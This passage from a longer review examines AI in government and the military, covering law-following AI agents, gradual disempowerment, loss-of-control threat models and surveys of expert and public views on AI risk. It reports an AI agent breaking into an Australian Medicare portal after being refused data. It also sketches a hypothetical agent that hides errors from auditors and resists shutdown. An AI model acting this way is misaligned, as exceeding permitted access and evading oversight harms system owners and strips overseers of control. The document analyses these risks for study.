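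The US Defense Department and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, clashed over such limits. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic didn't want the government to use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans, and didn't consider it ready for fully autonomous weapons. The government gave the company a label it ordinarily reserves for foreign adversaries and banned its technology across federal agencies. Anthropic sued. US commanders reportedly still used Claude to assess intelligence and identify targets during the strikes on Iran in March 2026, because it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove.

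None of this shows that the military crossed either of Anthropic's lines. But a government evidently can punish a supplier for setting limits while still using its product. Contracts therefore look like a weaker safeguard than Forethought hoped, at least when the customer is a national government at war.

### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

If software replaces officials who could have refused unlawful orders, perhaps the software should refuse such orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents in government should be loyal to their superiors only within the law. The paper is mainly about future agents that can do anything on a computer as well as a human expert can.

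Some researchers call an AI agent that isn't designed to obey the law an "AI henchman". It would do whatever its boss wanted, except when breaking the law could get the boss into trouble. Human officials who break the law may go to prison or lose a lawsuit, and fear of this restrains even those with few scruples, but it wouldn't restrain software.

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prisoner who will lose his eyesight unless he takes medicine every day. The warden wants to punish him for a disrespectful remark, so she forges a doctor's note and the prison pharmacy stops the medicine. Under US law the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner couldn't sue the agent, because legally it isn't a person. He couldn't successfully sue the pharmacy staff, because the forged note deceived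 them. In some states he couldn't sue the state either, so nobody would be liable for his injury.

Current AI models can read and apply laws with some reliability, so developers wouldn't have to translate every statute into computer code. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say that before giving an AI agent any power, governments should verify that it will obey the law, even when someone instructs it to break the law.

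A simpler solution would be to keep AI agents out of government. O'Keefe and colleagues don't rule this out, but they doubt it is wise because citizens would miss out on better services, regulators might need AI to supervise the AI that companies use, and rival countries might use AI agents anyway. Forethought expects that same rivalry to push armies into reckless deployment, so the last reason supports caution about as much as it supports adoption.

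The proposal's most serious weakness is that rulers can change the law. In an executive coup, a president may replace judges and pass new legislation until most of what he wants is legal. A law-following agent would then help him, while some human officials might still resign or refuse. The proposal works best against a sudden and clearly illegal order, such as sending soldiers to close the legislature.

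A state can also be too rigid. AXRP host Daniel Filan pointed out to Davidson that the United States exists because American colonists broke British law. Davidson conceded that even a nuanced version of the rule could prevent changes that turn out to be good. He suggested that in unclear cases an AI could predict how a Supreme Court acting in good faith would rule. That might work for a disputed election deadline, but such a court seems much less likely to approve a revolution.

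Researchers also have technical doubts about law-following AI. Forethought warns that a leader could use AI to write a legal justification clever enough to persuade the army's AI. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds existing legal models for giving an agent duties without the full rights of a legal person, but questions whether developers can reliably make such an agent obey the law. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records their ideas without presenting them as a consensus.

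Weapons make the problem worse. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that US policy requires autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but that such a weapon may act too fast for a commander to intervene, or in a place where the commander can't communicate with it. In those situations, only the weapon itself can refuse to carry out an unlawful attack.

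A weapon that can refuse a president's orders may also refuse them for the wrong reasons, like the disobedient robots people fear from films. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can be allowed to disobey. It suggests that if disobedience would be too risky, perhaps nobody should build such systems. That seems right for weapons that could kill thousands of people. But if a single armed police robot refused an order inappropriately, it would often do less harm than if it fired inappropriately, so letting it refuse is easier to defend.

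### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Citizens could lose power even if no leader plotted a coup and every machine obeyed the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over society's main systems until people could no longer recover it, even if no AI were hostile.

Some researchers argue that governments pay for schools and hospitals partly because they need healthy, educated people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. On this view, if AI does most of that work and the companies that own it pay most of the taxes, governments have less reason to listen to everyone else. Suppose a government raises 80 percent of its revenue from people's wages. A general strike would soon leave it short of money. If it later raises 80 percent from a handful of AI companies, it can ignore a strike and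 has a strong reason to listen to the companies instead.

Forethought makes a similar point by comparing AI to oil. Governments that live off natural resources instead of taxes often become less accountable to their citizens, which political scientists call the "resource curse". Norway, however, has enormous oil revenues and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. AI wealth may therefore be most dangerous where democracy is already weak.

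Retired people are another reason for doubt. They do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies court them because they vote in large numbers. This suggests that citizens don't need economic power to be heard, as long as elections are fair. But fair elections depend on officials who count the votes honestly and soldiers who won't help a loser stay in office. If AI replaced those people too, votes might offer much less protection. So the argument about gradual decline is strongest when combined with the argument about coups.

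People might also stop the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar scenario by Kasirzadeh, notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose power. People who were losing their jobs could still vote, and could demand limits on AI or a share of its profits. Whether they would do so depends largely on whether they noticed their loss of power in time, and the "failure by success" that Wuttke and colleagues predict suggests they might not.

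In armies the process could be faster. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* argues that commanders will keep replacing human operators because machines are faster and may be cheaper, until military operations become too complex for people to supervise. It concludes that the best arms control might be for each country to insist that its *adversaries* keep humans in command. A country might not trust the enemy's generals, but it would have even more to fear from machines that pursued military goals without compassion.

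*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and notes that no single agent causes it. The danger therefore comes from many companies and ministries each replacing people for sensible reasons, rather than from a malicious machine or one ambitious owner. Software can do much office work without a robot body, so robots matter only later, when machines start to take over physical work and soldiering. Safeguards have to address the effects on society, for instance by ensuring that people without jobs still have an income, because a rule about what one AI system may do would not help much.

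### AI that escapes human control

Loss of control is the concern closest to the popular fear of robot rulers. The argument is that AI systems will become capable of carrying out long plans in the real world, that some will pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and that people will be unable to correct them or switch them off. The AI wouldn't have to hate anyone or want power for its own sake. An agent assigned to reduce a benefits office's recorded errors might learn to hide errors from the auditors. A far more capable agent with the same flaw might also prevent the auditors from shutting it down, because it couldn't reach its target once it was off.

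The argument depends mostly on the claim that people would be unable to stop the AI system, and safety researchers and other AI specialists disagreed strongly about that claim in Field's small survey. Skeptics can point out that an AI system needs electricity, computers and human cooperation. People who take the risk seriously reply that a very capable system could copy itself to other computers, or make itself so useful that nobody wanted to shut it down. A government that had replaced its staff with AI would find a shutdown particularly hard, because it would lose its own administration.

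More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which summarizes research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a separate research priority. AI has never taken over a country, so experts can't estimate the risk from past takeovers. They have to judge it from laboratory tests, theoretical arguments and a few incidents, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

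In one of those incidents, in June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent without the usual safeguards to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent read internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or kept a way back in. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. In another incident, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and many other platforms, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

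The Medicare case supports two parts of the argument about loss of control. Nobody told the agent to break in, and it continued after the portal refused its requests. Nobody noticed the breach for weeks. OpenAI had recorded it internally by August 12 but didn't tell the Australian government until September 10, 83 days after it happened, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips. Government staff first saw the email about a day and a half later.

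But the agent was looking for statistics, and there is no sign that it tried to gain lasting power or avoid being shut down. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", and the portal was outdated and held no personal medical data. The case shows that an agent can break rules to complete an ordinary task. It is much weaker evidence that such an agent could keep control of a government system if people tried to remove it.

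The agent that OpenAI ran without the usual safeguards did not need a body to act. Taking over a country would require physical force at some point, but an AI system could in principle hack robots that the army already owned, or pay or deceive people into helping. This danger comes from the AI system itself, although its owners create the conditions for it, as OpenAI did with that agent. It can also combine with the danger of people using AI to seize power. Forethought describes a plotter who takes power with AI that only pretends to be loyal, and then loses the country to it.

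### Harms that already exist, and AI as a normal technology

Many researchers think these scenarios distract from what governments and companies are already doing with AI. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models argued in a 2023 statement that the harms of AI are happening now and result from the choices of the people and companies that deploy it. The critics' usual examples in government are biased risk scores, mass surveillance and decisions that nobody can explain or appeal.

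Their case has much better evidence than the others, because Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal actually happened. Both hurt people who had little power to defend themselves. The remedies are also fairly well known, and include telling people when software has affected a decision and giving them access to a human who can reverse it. A robot body is irrelevant to nearly all of this, and the danger clearly lies with the machine's owner. Even when a model is biased, officials choose to use it and decide how much evidence they need before acting on its output.

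But the need to act on present harms doesn't justify ignoring future ones. A successful coup may leave no court or newspaper able to correct it, so waiting for a first case makes little sense. The two concerns also overlap more than the dispute suggests. A surveillance system used to target immigrants today could be used to target opposition politicians after the next election. Public registers, independent audits and a working right of appeal would help in both situations.

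Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are skeptical of predictions of sudden AI takeover. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. They argue that an impressive new model doesn't change a hospital or a ministry overnight, because organizations have to adapt their work to it and do so slowly where mistakes are dangerous. This gives institutions time to learn from failures. They also distinguish an AI system's intelligence from its power, which they think depends largely on what people allow it to control. They expect keeping AI under control to become a large part of human work.

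They also oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted organizations for safety, since this would concentrate power and make society more fragile. They would rather make institutions resilient to accidents and misuse. Forethought also warns against centralizing AI development, though it expects far more powerful systems much sooner.

The US military's use of Claude is hard to reconcile with the claim that organizations move slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Few mistakes are more dangerous than hitting the wrong target, yet the military adopted a general-purpose model so quickly and thoroughly that it reportedly couldn't remove the model when the government wanted to. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that Claude supported human commanders rather than replacing them, which fits the gradual adoption they expect. But that answer depends on armies and governments wanting to keep people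 in charge. A president who wants police that never refuse an order has much less reason to go slowly than a hospital, which adopts AI cautiously because it fears killing patients and facing lawsuits.

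## Surveys that put the same questions to experts and the public

Forethought's fear of coups and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about a sudden takeover are the views of a few authors. Surveys can show what most people who work on AI believe, at least among those who respond. Comparing experts with the public is harder because the results of the 2026 polls varied widely with the wording, so the fairest comparisons use the same questions for both groups.

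### Pew's comparison of Americans and AI experts

One such comparison is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. The center surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. Most percentages below come from the center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2025), which lists the exact questions and answers.

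| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
| AI will one day be good enough to trust with important decisions for them | 13% | 51% |
| AI will have a negative effect on elections | 50% | 61% |
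| AI will have a negative effect on criminal justice | 32% | 31% |
| AI will have a positive effect on criminal justice | 18% | 32% |
| AI would decide parole worse than people do | 49% | 48% |
| Extremely or very concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55% | 57% |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | 58% | 56% |

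The experts were far more hopeful than the public about AI in general, but not about several uses that involve public power. A larger share of experts than of the public expected AI to harm elections, and the two groups were equally concerned about bias. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years* reports that 84 percent of experts expected AI to improve medical care, but they were evenly split on criminal justice. Their views also depended on the kind of decision, as Europeans' did in IE University's survey. Forty-one percent of experts thought AI would be better than people at deciding who gets a loan, but only 20 percent thought so about parole.

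Some of the agreement in the table is misleading because the public was much more likely to say they didn't know. On parole, 29 percent of the public and 16 percent of experts said this. Among people who gave an opinion, about 70 percent of the public and 57 percent of experts thought AI would do worse. On the same basis, about 74 percent of the public and 60 percent of experts wanted more control over AI in their lives. On elections, where the table shows experts as more pessimistic, about two thirds of those with an opinion in each group expected harm.

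The same applies to regulation, where 21 percent of the public and 16 percent of experts were unsure. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* swaps these two figures, but the answers add up to 100 percent only in the order given here. Sixty-two percent of the public and 53 percent of experts had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively.

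The question about major harm comes closest to the fear of a takeover, but it doesn't specify whether the AI would act on its own or at someone's command. The elections question is also open to interpretation, so respondents may have been thinking of fake videos, foreign interference or a government that manipulates its own voters.

Many experts also felt they lacked control over AI. Forty-six percent said they had little or no control over whether it is used in their lives, compared with 59 percent of the public.

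### How Pew chose its experts

Pew Research Center listed everyone it could find who lived in the United States and had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences included NeurIPS, meetings on fairness and on AI in government, and trade fairs such as the AI and Big Data Expo. A professor who studies biased algorithms and a company engineer who spoke at a trade fair could both qualify as experts if they confirmed that their work related to AI.

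The researchers found email addresses for 7,933 people. Their first 600 invitations brought very few responses, so they rewrote the invitation and later added a $25 gift card. In the end, 12 percent of the people on the list completed the survey.

The response rate for the public was even lower, with only about 3 percent of the people Pew tried to recruit over the years answering this survey. But Pew knows the age, education and other characteristics of the American population, so it can give more weight to underrepresented groups. Because no such figures exist for AI experts, Pew left their answers unweighted and says they represent only the experts who responded. Its margin of error of about 3 points accounts for chance but not for the possibility that enthusiasts were more willing to answer.

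Among the experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall share was 56 percent, which implies that about three quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the share would have been about 50 percent, still far above the public's 17 percent, so the experts' gender mix explains only a small part of the gap.

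University and company experts differed more in their trust in companies than in their general outlook on AI. Sixty percent of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at companies. But 55 percent of the university experts and 63 percent of the company experts expected AI to be good for the country.

### A smaller gap in 2026

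The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that included a question similar to Pew's. In that survey, 57.5 percent of experts and 42 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. Among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, the share was 69.8 percent.

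The experts' figure is almost the same as in 2024, so the gap is narrower almost entirely because the public's figure is 25 points higher than Pew's. Americans are unlikely to have become that much more hopeful, since Quinnipiac found that they expected more harm from AI in March 2026 than a year earlier. The difference more likely comes from who took part and which answers they could choose. The institute's panel members make repeated forecasts about AI, and people who agree to do that are probably more interested in technology than the randomly chosen households in Pew's panel. Pew's survey also let people answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", and about half of the public did.

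The size of the gap therefore depends on how a survey samples both the public and experts, but the two surveys found a gap in the same direction.

The new survey also asked whether AI will make people better or worse at difficult decisions. Most experts (58.3 percent) expected people to become better, while 36.9 percent of the public expected improvement and 39 percent expected decline. This disagreement matters for public offices that promise to have a human check the software's decisions, because such checks are of little use if officials lose the ability to judge a case themselves.

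### Likelihood and impact

A question such as "How worried are you?" combines judgments about how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Suppose faulty software has an 80 percent chance of wrongly stopping benefits for 100,000 people, and a takeover by machines has a 1 percent chance of leaving 300 million people under a government they can't remove. Multiplying each probability by the number of people gives 80,000 for the software and 3 million for the takeover. Someone who worries more about the takeover may therefore agree with a skeptic that it is very unlikely.

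For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) recruited 120 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and 400 registered US voters in October 2023. Each respondent rated 18 risks that might occur "within a decade or two", using separate sliders for likelihood, from 0 to 100 percent, and impact, from negligible to catastrophic.

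Voters rated the risks as more likely and more harmful than experts did. In the researchers' statistical model, the gap between the groups was about twice as large for impact as for likelihood. But the two groups ranked the classes of risk similarly. Both considered existential risks, such as the collapse of civilization, much less likely than economic or ethical risks but much more damaging. The main exceptions were misuse, such as terrorist attacks with AI weapons, and existential risks. Relative to other risks, voters rated misuse as more likely and more harmful than experts did, and existential risks as more likely.

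Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that disagreements about the likelihood of a harm need different evidence from disagreements about its impact. People who disagree about likelihood need to examine what could cause the harm, while those who disagree about impact need to work out what would happen afterward, including whether institutions could recover.

Three of the 18 risks correspond fairly well to the three concerns about machines in authority:

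- **Takeover by machines:** Very advanced AI overtakes the world's governments and imposes a form of government that most people find unacceptable.
- **Decision by machines in office:** Biased AI increases discrimination, with criminal sentencing and policing among the examples.
- **Use of machines by those in power:** A country gains an advantage in AI that shifts global power toward authoritarianism.

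None of these matches is exact. The question about bias also covers hiring and mortgages. The question about authoritarianism is mainly about foreign governments, so it doesn't capture the fear that one's own president will use robots against opponents. The takeover question excludes machine rule that people come to like, because it describes an AI government that most people reject.

### Which risks people connect

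Experts and voters who thought an AI government would be very damaging tended to think the same of a collapse of civilization, with a correlation of 0.81 among experts and 0.74 among voters. Most people who feared machine rule apparently saw it as a catastrophe rather than an unpleasant kind of bureaucracy.

Experts who rated the impact of authoritarianism or a war between great powers as severe also tended to rate catastrophic risks as severe. Voters' impact ratings didn't show this pattern. But voters who expected misuse of AI also tended to expect political and economic harm, and those who expected political harm also tended to expect catastrophe. Experts mostly judged the likelihood of these outcomes separately.

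Such correlations show only that people who rated one risk highly tended to rate the other highly too. They don't show that experts think dictatorship leads to catastrophe, or that voters expect terrorism to cause a financial crash. The voters' looser groupings may partly reflect people who moved every slider to roughly the same place. Respondents typically finished the survey in about ten minutes, which left less than 18 seconds for each of the 36 ratings.

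The sample of experts is the study's main weakness. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 machine-learning authors and offered $50 for ten minutes' work, and 120 (1.5 percent) took part. The email's subject line announced a survey on AI risks, while the advertisement for voters mentioned only "societal issues". The subject line could have attracted experts who were already worried, in which case the gap between voters and typical experts would be wider than the survey found. It could also have attracted skeptics who wanted their views counted. Nationality may explain some of the differences, since the experts came from around the world and the voters only from the United States.

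More than half of the experts and more than half of the voters wanted international bodies, treaties and nongovernmental organizations to manage the risks of advanced AI. Voters were less willing than experts to leave the task to national governments, and more in favor of slowing or pausing AI development. Their distrust of governments is more consistent with a fear of rulers who use machines than with a fear of the machines themselves.

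### What AI researchers expect

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 but not the public. More than half of the researchers said authoritarian rulers' use of AI to control their populations deserves "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, though 48 percent of that group still saw at least a 5 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

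According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, news reports reduced the survey's results to the claim that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure was only the median answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* adapted a version of the question that 1,321 researchers had answered. That version also covered human disempowerment, so someone who expected people to survive under machine rule could have given a high number.

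Experts are also sensitive to wording. The researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but put the same chance on the full automation of every occupation by 2116. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, defines both in terms of machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the two dates should be close. Since experts' answers differed by 69 years on such similar questions, their probabilities for a takeover can't be very precise either.

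*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. People who doubted the field's potential would have had less reason to join it. But optimism about progress can make someone more worried about the consequences, so this bias doesn't necessarily make the reported risks too low.

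*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Their most common concerns were the concentration of power and AI-assisted progress made in secret. Academics were more skeptical than company researchers that progress would accelerate explosively.

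These concerns are close to Forethought's argument about exclusive access, and they suggest that some people who don't specialize in AI safety share this view. But 25 interviews can't show how common the view is.

### When the experts are safety researchers

Safety researchers give much higher estimates of extinction risk than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and existential risk at one meeting gave a median estimate of 25 percent, and a mean of 34 percent, for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. This survey and the one of AI researchers in general were more than two years apart and asked different questions, but that probably doesn't explain all of the fivefold gap between their medians. People who expect a catastrophe are also more likely to attend a meeting about preventing it.

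Some individual estimates are higher still. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50 percent without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Hubinger's and Williams's estimates aren't directly comparable, because they cover different periods and Williams's assumes no regulation or slowdown. People with dramatic estimates are also more likely to make the news.

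If Pew had surveyed only safety researchers, the gap on major harm would probably have disappeared or reversed, with experts more worried than the public. The effect on questions about parole or benefits is harder to guess, because safety researchers' estimates of extinction risk don't show whether they trust software to make those decisions.

Field also found that safety researchers were more inclined than their colleagues to think that existing machine-learning methods could produce artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he defined as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. They also rejected the claim that AGI is too far away to worry about (1.86, compared with 3.18 and 2.93). Disagreement about when AGI will arrive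 is therefore a plausible source of the disagreement about risk, although only about seven safety researchers answered.

Field sorts experts into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent, but the camps overlap a good deal. In his survey, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 percent that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

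Respondents who wanted AGI soon were more confident that people could switch off a badly behaved AI (an average of 3.4) than those who wanted it never to be developed (1.8). Believing that AI can be switched off may lead people to favor rapid development, or wanting rapid development may make that belief easier to hold.

### Public alarm or expert complacency

Gruetzemacher and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap and conclude that they can't tell from their data which is correct. Voters may overestimate the risks because some, such as terrorism, provoke strong emotions. Experts may underestimate the risks because they have an incentive to dismiss dangers that their own work helps create.

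The ratings of terrorist attacks fit the explanation about alarm, since voters gave misuse unusually high scores even relative to their other answers. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that the public expects slower AI progress than experts do, whereas voters should expect faster progress if their alarm came from an exaggerated idea of what machines can do. The institute asked when AI would reach an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2030, while the public's median was 2037. The public also expected AI to have less impact on society by 2040 than experts did.

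Both groups may have been too cautious about progress. The public predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would manage tasks of about three hours at that success rate, while experts predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the research organization METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model could manage tasks of three hours and six minutes. That was slightly above the public's prediction and not far below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. Even if AI also passes the experts' figure, that won't show that experts underestimate the danger, because a more capable system isn't necessarily harder to control.

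Pew Research Center's results give some support to the explanation that experts are complacent. Experts who work for companies trust companies much more than university experts do, and 76 percent of all the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. But general complacency doesn't explain why experts were as concerned as the public about bias, or why they expected AI to harm elections.

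A third possibility is that both groups are partly describing their own prospects. An AI engineer has good reason to expect a higher salary and more interesting work. A clerk has good reason to expect to be worse off if she thinks a program will take her job and then process her unemployment claim. Experts and the public could agree on every forecast about the technology and still disagree about whether it will be good for the country, because they would be thinking of different people.
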